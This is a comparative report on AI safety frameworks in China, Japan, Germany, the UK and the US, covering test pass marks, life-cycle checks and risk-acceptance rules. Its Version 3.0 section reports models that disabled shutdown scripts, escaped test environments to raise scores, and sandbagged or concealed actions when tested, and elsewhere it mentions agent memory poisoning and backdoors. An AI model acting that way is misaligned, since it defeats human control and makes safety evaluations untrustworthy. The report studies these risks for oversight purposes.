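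A single bad item is enough to fail some requirements. The assessor checks at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information, and the provider must have the person's consent or another legal basis for using any that appears. The provider must keep collection records for data it gathered itself, and none of a further sample of 100 items may come from places whose owners had forbidden collection. Sellers of commercial data must vouch for its source, quality and safety. A provider that uses data from outside mainland China must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but TC260 gives no ratio.

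Ordinary web pages contain many names, so a strict reading of the rule on personal information would make the pages hard to use unless a legal exception applied. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Testing the answers

The test of the finished model starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering every language and type of output that the service offers. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the remaining 870 can be on any of the risks. New questions must be added at least once a month. The share of answers free of all 31 risks is called the qualified rate.

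| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People judge the model's answers | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Software judges the model's answers | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |

A 90% mark does not mean that users can expect one prohibited answer in ten. The test questions concern the listed risks, while most users of a recipe assistant, for example, ask about cooking. The test also applies to the model's output before any further processing, and a service may have a filter that blocks some of the bad answers before users see them.

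Apart from sampling uncertainty, the overall pass mark can hide a model's failure on a single risk, because TC260 sets no separate pass mark for each one. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about discrimination by health, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, pass everything else and score 97.5%. The German assessor found a similar problem, with every missed fragment in the sweetcorn. The appendix also contains no test questions, so two services can earn the same score on tests of very different difficulty.

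A chatbot that refused every question would produce no prohibited content and would have an excellent qualified rate. For its refusal tests, TC260 therefore calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. With a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model may wrongly answer at most 15 and wrongly refuse at most 15.

The bank of questions to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A general chatbot has to answer questions on these subjects even if a nervous company would prefer it to avoid them. For example, it has to explain how the National People's Congress works without saying anything that falls under the first group of risks. A specialised model such as the recipe assistant need not answer questions about history,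 but the assessor then moves history to the bank of questions to refuse, and the assistant has to refuse them reliably.

The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% qualified rate are in the main text, but the sample sizes, the 96% and 98% marks for training data and the refusal percentages are in Appendix B, which is only "for reference". On refusals, the main text says only that providers should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer the rest. An assessor could therefore depart from the refusal percentages more easily than from the qualified rate.

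The rules set no general pass mark for accuracy. Providers must take technical measures to make answers more accurate and useful, and the assessor checks that their technical plans include them. Gross inaccuracy is listed as a risk mainly for services such as medical or financial information. The recipe assistant could probably still pass if it gave the wrong cooking time for peas in half its answers, though wrong advice about poisonous beans might count as endangering someone's health.

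### Staff, records and updates

Appendix B divides the assessment into 22 items, three of which require the assessor to compare a percentage with a limit. For most of the others, the assessor reads policies, samples records, tries out the service's settings or interviews staff. The standard therefore tests more than outcomes, although it is well known for its percentages.

Much of this work concerns the people who label training data. They must take a course and pass an assessment before they start, and must later retrain and be reassessed. They cannot review their own labels. Every label meant to make the model safer needs approval from at least one reviewer. For other labels, reviewers check a sample from each batch and discard the whole batch if they find illegal or unhealthy content.

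While the service is running, the provider must also watch for malicious inputs, handle complaints, keep backups and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Users who repeatedly enter prohibited content can lose access. Users must also be able to stop the provider from training on what they type. If that option is in a menu, it should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

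After an important update, the provider must repeat its safety assessment in-house, and the assessor checks for a record. TC260 does not define "important", so a company that adjusts its model every week can decide for itself which updates qualify. A change that seems minor to its engineers may still affect what the model refuses.

For these duties, the assessor often confirms that a procedure exists without testing how well it works. For example, providers must regularly look for backdoors, hidden weaknesses that an attacker can use to control a model. The assessor checks the provider's methods and records, but nobody has to plant a backdoor to test whether the provider finds it. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a data and technology centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged a similar gap in September 2026. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's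 state radio, Wang said that regular expert testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails was still urgently needed.

The rules for passing are stricter than in a Fraunhofer assessment. Apart from a few optional points, a provider has to achieve every expected result within an item to pass it. A chatbot with a qualified rate of 99% still fails the item on outputs if it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer, and the assessor cannot let the high qualified rate make up for the refusals.

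### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. The standard gets its force from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, binding rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other state bodies in July 2023. The CAC runs a filing system under these rules, and TC260 wrote the standard partly to support that system. Following the standard gives a provider the kind of evidence officials expect, and a provider that ignores it would presumably have to convince them in some other way.

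The duty to file or register applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that they could influence what the public thinks or move people to act together. This clearly includes a general chatbot. A recipe assistant is a less obvious case, although its users could still ask it about politics.

The procedure depends on the model, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of completed filings from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If an application directly calls a model that somebody else has already filed, its provider registers with the local cyberspace office. Other services within the rules complete the full filing with the national CAC. The vegetable company would therefore have a much simpler task if it rented a filed model than if it trained its own.

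By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed a registration. The 133 new filings in September and October included three services that run on mobile phones. Foreign companies' products also go through the system. Apple Intelligence was among seven on-phone services whose filings the CAC announced in July, according to Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), a brief item from a Chinese financial news outlet. These totals show that many companies can complete the process, but they are little help in judging how demanding it is, because the CAC's notice omits the number of services it turned away or sent back for more work.

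The filing system can also make optional parts of the standard mandatory. GB/T 45654-2025 makes it optional to tell the public which foundation model a service uses, but the CAC's notice requires applications already in use to prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

### Framework 2.0

All 31 risks concern the content of data and answers. A separate TC260 document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, covers the danger of a model escaping its operators' control. TC260 first published the framework in 2024 and released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Version 2.0 kept the earlier structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

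The framework is not binding. It lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. The grade of a risk depends on how capable the AI is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The recipe assistant would presumably score low on the first two, but might score higher on the third if a hundred million people used it. A system that controls a power station could deserve a high grade with only one customer. AIST's table of safety levels does not take the number of users into account in this way.

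Sheehan and Singer find the grading system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 expects sector regulators to adapt it to their fields, and ten days after publishing version 2.0 it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with NIST's but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. The first version offers some precedent, as four months after its release TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, the yearly updates are a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws.

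Version 2.0 has an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, starting with loss of control. People should have a system of control at critical stages so that they keep the final decision. For extreme situations, TC260 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator shut a system down at once. The button that stops the belt on the vegetable line is similar, and it helps only if the worker notices the danger in time and the machine cannot disable the button.

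The framework also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. One proposed remedy is to keep such sensitive material out of the training data. Another of TC260's concerns is that criminals could turn open models, which anyone can download and modify, into malicious ones. It proposes a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, but Sheehan and Singer consider this countermeasure unsatisfying.

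### Version 3.0

TC260 followed version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 3.0 is not mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

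TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three grading factors and pays much more attention to agents, which now have their own appendix. An agent may hold passwords, call other programs and remember earlier tasks, and each of these abilities creates new risks. If the recipe assistant could also order ingredients, an attacker might plant a false instruction in its memory to have them delivered elsewhere. The qualified rate would be a poor measure of this risk, because the assistant's text might be entirely harmless. The CAC and two other government bodies had already issued a separate policy on agents in May 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

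TC260 now cites reported behaviour as well as possible dangers when it discusses loss of control. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after they were ordered to shut down. Others broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times. CNR reports that Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to write version 3.0, told state media that the version's approach to assessment combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

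Another reported behaviour is directly relevant to GB/T 45654-2025. Some models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a more favourable result. TC260 concedes that this challenges the effectiveness of safety evaluations. Adding new questions every month makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers, but a model can still notice that a long series of questions about separatism and state secrets is probably a test.

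## Which stages of a model's life does each framework cover?

China's main check comes just before a service opens to the public. The other countries' documents put their main checks at different points, and this affects which dangers people find in time. The table compares AIST's 2022 guideline, the Fraunhofer catalog, AMLAS, NIST's framework and GB/T 45654-2025. The rows match only roughly because some documents combine stages that others separate.

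| Stage | Japan | Germany | UK (AMLAS) | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Trial phase, then requirements | Profile and risk analysis | Scoping, requirements | Plan and design | (no separate stage) |
| Data | Main development: prepare datasets | Measures for data | Data | Collect and process data | Check sources, then the collected data |
| Training | Main development: train repeatedly | Measures for the AI component | Learning | Build and use model | Rules for labelling and for the training environment |
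| Testing | Main development: quality check | Test results, as part of the measures above | Verification | Verify and validate | Test answers and refusals |
| Installation or launch | Main development: test the whole system | Measures for embedding | Deployment | Deploy and use | File or register the service |
| Use | Monitoring and operation | Measures for operation | (no separate stage) | Operate and monitor | Monitor, handle complaints, reassess after important updates |
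| **Decisive check** | Quality check before operation | Overall assessment of the application | Independent verification | Decision whether to proceed | Assessment before the service opens |

The American entry in the last row is the least clear-cut, because NIST draws its stages as a circle and calls for testing at every stage, and an organisation can stop at any point.

### From trial to operation in Japan

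In the trial phase, a team finds out what a model might achieve and what could go wrong. The vegetable factory's engineers might train a rough detector on 500 photographs and discover that it mistakes pale stalks for plastic. AIST lets them work by trial and error at this point because they will recheck their conclusions during main development.

Main development starts once the team has settled what the system must do. The engineers turn the requirements into a plan for the data, prepare the datasets and train models until one passes the quality check. They then install it on the line and test everything together. If that test fails, they revise the requirements and repeat the whole model-building loop. AIST advises them to keep accurate records of each step so they can see what a change will affect and avoid repeating work unnecessarily.

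During operation, the team keeps monitoring quality because the original data may have misrepresented the real line or the line may have changed. AIST distinguishes two ways of updating a model. Developers can retrain it in their own environment and test it before installing it, or the system can keep learning automatically while it runs.

The detector's first months on the real line, when a worker checks every bag, are also a kind of trial, but AIST treats them as a complete cycle of development and operation. The team's findings from those months count as trial results for the next cycle, in which the detector runs without the worker. A company therefore can't avoid the quality check by calling real use a trial.

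Fraunhofer has also moved towards continuous assurance since it published its catalog. *Trustworthy AI Operations* (Fink, Helmer et al., 2026) adds the catalog's six dimensions to the usual cycle of developing, releasing and monitoring machine learning systems. One of its tools is the decision record, in which a team writes down an important choice at the time. A year later, an assessor can read why the team chose a certain model instead of relying on people's memories.

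### What each check assumes

The Japanese guideline and AMLAS both assume that developers know how a model will be used before they train it. Developers can then derive requirements from the possible harms, and use those requirements to decide what data they need. The approach is thorough, but it depends heavily on the initial analysis. AIST warns that a team that overlooks a situation during this analysis has few chances to notice before the final system test or actual operation.

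Fraunhofer assumes that the application is the right thing to judge. An assessor can start from what the application is for, even if the model inside it was trained long before anyone thought of that use. But the assessor may not have access to all of the application's parts. Mock and colleagues give the example of a bought-in program that reads text from images. Assessors often struggle to decide how to judge such a component and where its supplier's responsibility ends. The problem is worse with a foundation model, which is far more complex than a text reader.

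The Chinese standard places its decisive check at public release. This timing suits most of its 31 risks. A defamatory answer, for example, does little harm until somebody outside the company reads it. The timing is less suited to a model that can take actions, because such a model can delete files or attack a computer before release.

NIST's more flexible arrangement depends on an organisation acting on bad news whenever it arrives. That is easier during planning than in the week before a launch, when the organisation has spent the money and announced the date.

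### When the maker doesn't know the use

Foundation models do not fit the assumption behind the Japanese guideline and AMLAS. In its 2025 guideline on generative AI, AIST says that the developer of a foundation model cannot fix the model's final use and trains it for a wide range of possible uses. The company that builds a service on the model knows what it will be used for but takes no part in that training, and can manage quality only from the adaptation stage on.

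AIST's older guideline already had rules for reusing somebody else's model, and they show how much has changed. AIST gave developers three options:

- They could carry out quality management afresh for the new use, including detailed checks of the old training data.
- They could rely on the original developer's records, if the new use fell within the uses that developer had planned for.
- Where the use needed only a relatively low level of quality, they could treat the old data as unknown and concentrate on testing.

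A company that rents a foundation model usually can't use the first option because it can't see the training data. The second rarely works because the model's maker had no definite list of uses to plan for. The remaining option is testing, which AIST recommended only for undemanding uses.

AIST's 2025 guideline judges a system built on a large language model against the functions its users require. In a conventional detector, the training data implicitly specify what the system should do, so developers spend most of their effort on the data. A large language model's training data don't describe the particular service it is used for, and the model has many abilities that the service doesn't need. Developers therefore have to draw out the useful abilities and suppress the rest.

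AIST does not cover the foundation model itself, for two reasons. The first is that few companies in the world can build an advanced one. The second is that very few qualities are needed for every possible use, so a model could have all of them and still be unsuitable for a particular job.

### Who holds the evidence

AIST divides responsibility among three groups. The maker of the foundation model is responsible for the training data and the model. The company that builds or provides the service is responsible for the other components and the system as a whole. Users must not misuse the system, expect too much of it or become dependent on it.

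The evidence is split in much the same way. For the factory's cleaning assistant, the model maker has the training data, the training records and its own test results. The factory's engineers have the cleaning manual, their instructions to the model, the test questions and the logs of real conversations. The cleaners know which of the three slicers they are asking about. If the assistant names the wrong disinfectant, the engineers can check whether it found the right page of the manual, but not whether the model learned something false about disinfectants in training.

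In AIST's example of a contract for a custom-made detector, the client supplies the data sources and reviews the developer's test reports, and the two sides can agree on who checks what. A service builder has no such say over a foundation model, so AIST advises builders to prefer models whose makers disclose enough about them.

AIST hopes for a standard "AI BOM", or bill of materials, in which makers would describe a model and how they assembled its training data. Builders could use it to choose between models. It could also help the maker and the builder divide liability when a model's limitations cause damage. No such standard existed in autumn 2024, although AI companies, an industry consortium and the EU were each working on ways to document models.

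Buying a model is now in effect a stage of development. ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, includes acquisition and supply processes that procurement teams can use, according to iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*.

### Three hard cases

The split between maker and builder causes problems when a model changes without warning, when its maker uses it before release, and when anyone can download it. The table shows where people following each document would have the best chance of noticing these problems.

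| | Silent update | Internal use before release | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | In operation, by retesting | When an internal tool enters trial operation | When a company selects the model for a service |
| Germany | In operation, through measures to control changes | Only if someone assesses the internal tool as an application | When someone assesses an application built on the model |
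| UK (AMLAS) | No stage for it, so the safety case goes out of date | At scoping, but the method suits few such models | At scoping, by whoever builds a specific system |
| US | In operation, by monitoring bought-in models | From planning onwards | Before the maker publishes the model |
| China | When the provider reassesses after an "important" update | Not under the standard | When someone opens a public service |

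Suppose the supplier of the cleaning assistant's model replaces the model overnight but keeps its name. This fits neither of the two kinds of update in AIST's older guideline, because the factory's engineers didn't retrain the model and the assistant didn't learn anything while running. The change also bypasses all three approvals that companies should give a new system under AIST's 2026 guideline on multimodal AI: before introducing it, during a limited launch and before full use.

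The same guideline recommends that the contract require the supplier to announce new versions, and that the factory record which version produced each answer, repeat its tests after a change and be able to return to the old version. But a small factory has little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and it can return to the old model only if the supplier still offers it. If the supplier doesn't announce a new version, the factory's log won't reveal the change, because it will show the same model name as before.

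The engineers therefore need to repeat their tests on a schedule. If the assistant used to answer 194 of the 200 manual questions correctly and now answers 180, they will know that something has changed. A drop to 190 could easily be chance, so they should also read the answers that differ. NIST similarly expects organisations to monitor the pre-trained models they use, and Fraunhofer's assessors look for measures to control changes over time. AMLAS is weaker here because it has no later stage in which a team routinely checks whether the assumptions recorded in the safety case about the system and its surroundings still hold.

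A developer may give an unreleased model access to its own servers and let it write software for months. GB/T 45654-2025 doesn't cover this internal use, because the public has no access to the model. TC260 notes that models have already broken out of test environments, so serious harm can occur before the standard's decisive check.

AIST's reasoning about trials on a real production line implies that the developer's internal tool is already in operation and needs its own quality check. The 2025 guideline could apply to the tool as a system, but not to the making of the model inside it. A Fraunhofer assessor could also examine the tool if the developer asked.

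NIST's framework fits best because it covers planning and development as well as deployment. A developer following it would have to consider what the model could do on the company's servers before giving it access to them. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to proceed, so outsiders may never hear about a bad result.

**Public weights.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

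This has advantages for an honest service builder. A downloaded copy stays the same unless its user changes it, so the cleaning assistant's engineers could test exactly the model they will use. They could also retrain it for their own purposes, which AIST notes is difficult with commercial models whose makers keep the details secret. Some open projects also publish their training and evaluation data, giving builders evidence that makers normally withhold.

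AIST says little about misuse because a voluntary guideline has no effect on people who mean harm. Such a guideline won't stop someone who downloads a model to write malicious software, but the model's maker may be willing to follow guidance before publishing it. Fraunhofer's assessors won't see a copy that such a person has altered, because that person won't ask for an assessment. China's filing system covers anyone who offers the public a service based on the model, but not someone who runs it privately.

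The decision to publish is therefore the most important check, and NIST's framework covers it most clearly, as part of deciding whether to deploy. The maker has to think about misuse at that point, because it can't monitor the copies or switch them off afterwards. If it later finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected model, but it can't make anyone stop using the old one.

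## How much remaining risk does each framework accept?

Wherever a framework places its decisive check, somebody has to decide how much risk may remain when a system passes it. Engineers who build railways, chemical plants and control systems faced this choice long before AI developers did, and three of their rules help explain what the AI frameworks do.

### Three older rules

British law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under a 1949 court judgment against the National Coal Board, an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives two easy cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it saved five workers from bruised knees, but not if it prevented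 an explosion that could kill 150 people.

HSE has no formula for the cases in between, and its inspectors mostly compare an employer's precautions with established good practice. When they need a calculation, HSE cites rules of thumb that started with its nuclear inspectors. A precaution that protects workers may cost up to three times its benefit before the cost counts as grossly disproportionate. For the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

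ALARP applies between two outer limits, which HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* expresses as one person's risk of death in a year:

- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public.
- **Tolerable if ALARP:** between those limits and 1 in a million.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million, where HSE doesn't usually ask for more.

HSE treats the numbers as guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. It has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where the estimated frequency of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed once in 5,000 years.

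Germany's rule, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), is based on the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, which is about ten. Under the European railway standard EN 50126, a single technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that rate, since people are exposed to many systems at once. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) uses recent death rates to calculate a limit of about 2.5 deaths per million people a year. The standard's figures date from the 1980s, when more children died, and give a looser limit of ten per million. A system that meets the MEM limit passes even if a cheap precaution would make it safer, whereas ALARP would require its owner to take that precaution.

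The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 apply to equipment that protects people, such as an emergency brake. Engineers estimate the risk without the equipment, compare it with a target, and assign a SIL according to how much of the excess risk the equipment has to remove. They choose the target themselves because the standard doesn't set one.

| SIL | Chance of dangerous failure per use, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
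|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that wears out. Software faults are present from the start rather than caused by wear, so the standard calls for stricter software development methods at higher SILs instead of a calculated failure rate.

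### Where the AI frameworks use these rules

The UK has the most direct link to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), because British safety engineers usually use it to decide how much risk a safety case may accept. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) divides the argument into a claim that the risk is tolerable and a claim that it is ALARP, but warns that the likelihood of failure may be hard to state for machine learning. Without that likelihood, engineers can't tell how a system's risk compares with the limits set by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Standards for self-driving vehicles also refer to ALARP, according to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023).

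*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that ALARP can be too strict for new technology, by requiring more work on a risk that people already accept, and also too lax, by leaving a serious risk in place because no practicable way to reduce it exists yet. HSE's upper limit is a good answer to the second problem in principle. Britain banned the cancer-causing chemical 2-naphthylamine, for example, because nobody could be confident of controlling it. For an immature AI system, though, there may be no risk estimate to trigger such a ban.

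Japan based its grades on IEC 61508 but did not adopt the standard's failure rates. AISL 1 corresponds roughly to SIL 1, and a SIL 1 function in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The vegetable detector misses a contaminated bag every ten days, yet its developers could complete every task that AISL 1 requires. The AISL resembles the software part of IEC 61508, where a higher level means more careful work.

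In the other three countries the link is only an analogy. Neither the Fraunhofer catalog nor the EU AI Act sets a MEM limit, though the Act requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable". A company that follows NIST's framework chooses its own limit, which is somewhat like HSE's upper one. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes the drawback of this in railways, where companies choose the values in their own risk charts, so one may class a risk as unacceptable while another only considers reducing it. China's 90% pass mark can't be converted into any of these units, because it is a share of answers to test questions, not a person's chance of being hurt.

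### A chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about doses. In this example, with invented numbers, 50,000 customers each ask two questions a year, and one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. Most people notice the mistake or recover, but one dangerous answer in 100 kills somebody. That makes 100 dangerous answers and one death a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 for each customer.

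In a second version, a pharmacist checks every answer before the customer sees it and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. Five a year get through, and somebody dies about once in twenty years, so the yearly risk falls to 1 in a million.

Without the pharmacist, the risk is eight times the recent MEM limit, so the chatbot fails that test. But the risk is only a fifth of HSE's upper limit for the public, so it could be tolerable under the British rule if nobody can reasonably reduce it. The pharmacist's check takes two minutes per answer and costs about £133,000 a year at £40 an hour. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008. At that value, avoiding 0.95 deaths a year would be worth nearly £1.6 million, about twelve times the cost, so ALARP requires the check.

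A second pharmacist who caught 95% of the remaining errors would cost another £133,000 but bring benefits worth only about £78,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject this because the cost is 1.7 times the benefit, but that ratio is still within the factor of two that ALARP applies to low public risks. HSE would probably not insist on the second pharmacist, because the risk is already at the broadly acceptable limit.

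The five AI frameworks produce very different kinds of result for the same chatbot.

| Framework | No pharmacist | Pharmacist checks every answer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (AIST) | Level comes from an IEC 61508 analysis | Level still comes from that analysis, and may be lower | The developers and their client |
| Germany (Fraunhofer) | High need for reliability, probably not met | Same need, with the pharmacist as a safeguard | The assessor |
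| UK (safety case) | The claim that the risk is ALARP fails | The claim holds if evidence supports the 95% | The company argues, and reviewers and any regulator judge |
| US (NIST) | Exceeds a documented tolerance of ten dangerous answers a year | Meets it | The company |
| China (GB/T 45654-2025) | Qualified rate of at least 90% | The same test and the same 90% | The state sets the mark, and assessors judge the answers |

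In the vegetable factory, a worker's presence lowered the detector's AISL automatically. AIST allows no automatic reduction where somebody could die, and refers developers to IEC 61508 whether or not a person checks the output. The chatbot's developers can still use the pharmacist's presence to lower its level, but they have to justify this in their analysis. If they decided that the worst outcome was a serious injury, the table would automatically give AISL 0.2 with the pharmacist. The result therefore depends heavily on whether they consider death a possible outcome. AIST also wrote the table for supervised learning, so applying it to a chatbot built on a foundation model goes beyond its intended use.

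Fraunhofer's assessor has no preset limit either. A careful assessor might set separate limits for children's doses and for medicines with a narrow safe range, and might test the pharmacist's check along with the model.

The weakest point in the safety case is the 95% figure. The pharmacist reads about 270 answers a day and meets a dangerous one roughly every four days. After approving 1,000 correct answers, the pharmacist may stop reading closely. A reviewer should list this as a doubt, which the company could address by adding known errors to the queue.

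The American result depends on the tolerance the company wrote down. If the company had set the limit at 200 dangerous answers a year instead of ten, it would not need the pharmacist.

The pharmacist's check does not affect the Chinese qualified rate, because assessors test the model's output before anyone processes it further. The check would count towards a separate requirement that medical information services have protection "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario", in CSET's translation. The standard gives no number for this. The provider also has to justify using generative AI in that field at all. The qualified rate is a poor measure of dosing errors, since a sample of 1,000 questions might include only ten that test for grossly inaccurate answers.

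### What a pass mark proves

Suppose an assessor samples 1,000 answers and finds 900 acceptable. If the questions are a random sample of those the model might face, the standard error of the 90% acceptance rate is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 88% to 92%.

A service slightly below the mark therefore has a fair chance of passing, and one slightly above it can fail.

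| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A provider whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% passes about one time in six. If it repeated the test with new questions without disclosing the earlier attempts, it would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in four attempts. The Chinese standard makes a lucky pass less likely by requiring a second check by software. If that check used a separate sample and the software judged exactly as people do, the same provider would pass both only about 3% of the time. An authority that wanted 95% confidence in a true rate of at least 90% could instead require about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000.

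The sample is reasonably large for its purpose. It can distinguish a service that gives prohibited answers to a tenth of the test questions from one that does so for a seventh. The dosing chatbot needs a test that can detect one dangerous answer in 1,000, which is much harder.

### Failures too rare for testing

A perfect score on 300 contaminated bags could not rule out a miss rate of about 1%. Similarly, a chatbot that answers 1,000 dosing questions without a dangerous mistake could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, because a chatbot with that rate would have about a 5% chance of making no dangerous mistakes in the test ((1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On 100,000 questions a year, that rate would produce about 300 dangerous answers, three times the number in the example.

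The required sample is roughly three divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out. Showing that no more than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. With one failure, the total rises to about 4,700. Showing that no more than five answers in 100,000 are dangerous and get past the pharmacist takes 60,000 answers without a failure.

For equipment that people rarely need, showing SIL 1 would take about 30 successful trials and SIL 4 about 30,000, which is feasible if each trial is cheap and realistic. For equipment in continuous use, showing even the loosest failure rate in SIL 1 would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure, and SIL 4 would take 34,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 34 years to show SIL 4. The copies would also have to face different situations, because a thousand identical chatbots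 answering the same question provide little more evidence than one.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that testing could not establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours, the level aircraft controls need. They also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the system takes a vote. The calculated reliability is very high if the versions are assumed to fail independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often all the versions fail together would take as long as testing one ultra-reliable program. Likewise, a pharmacist who catches 95% of errors on common medicines may catch far fewer on a rare one, where the chatbot is also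 most likely to be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that after a long run without failures, a system has only about an even chance of lasting as long again, if the tester had no useful information beforehand. Under that condition, a chatbot that has given 1,000 safe answers has roughly a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 safely. Prior evidence, such as a good development process or a record with similar products, can justify more confidence, but they found that it falls far short of supporting a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Anyone who claims that rate after a short test is therefore relying mostly on what they believed before it.

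van Veen has the same doubt about railways. The EU rule for rail requires no further risk reduction once a technical failure that could cause a catastrophe occurs at most once in a billion operating hours, but van Veen questions whether tests would reveal even failures a hundred or a thousand times more frequent.

Junietz and colleagues accept that nobody can prove an automated car safe enough before its launch, and recommend watching it closely in use and correcting faults quickly. They cite aviation, where each new generation of airliners at first had more fatal accidents per flight than the existing fleet, but became the safest within five to ten years. The argument is fair for airliners, whose crews and operators have to report accidents and near misses, but weaker for the chatbot, because a customer who takes a wrong dose at home may never connect the illness with the answer.

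### What an average hides

The average risk can also be low while some people face a risk that few would accept. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying from domestic gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, which is below the broadly acceptable limit. HSE still acted against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants, many of them young, faced a much higher risk than average.

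The chatbot's risk could be just as uneven. Suppose 1,000 of its 50,000 customers ask about babies, and half the deaths occur among those babies. Without a pharmacist, each baby's yearly risk is 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's upper limit for the public, although the average over all customers is well within that limit. HSE therefore assesses the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to a hazard, and makes sure that one represents each exposed group. The chatbot's developers could do the same with a six-kilogram baby and a patient with failing kidneys.

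Another weakness of pass marks is that they usually count every failure equally. An answer that recommends half the useful dose of a cough syrup lowers the score as much as one that recommends a fatal dose of a heart medicine. A system's score could therefore rise from 98% to 99% because its cough syrup answers were corrected, while it still recommended the fatal doses.

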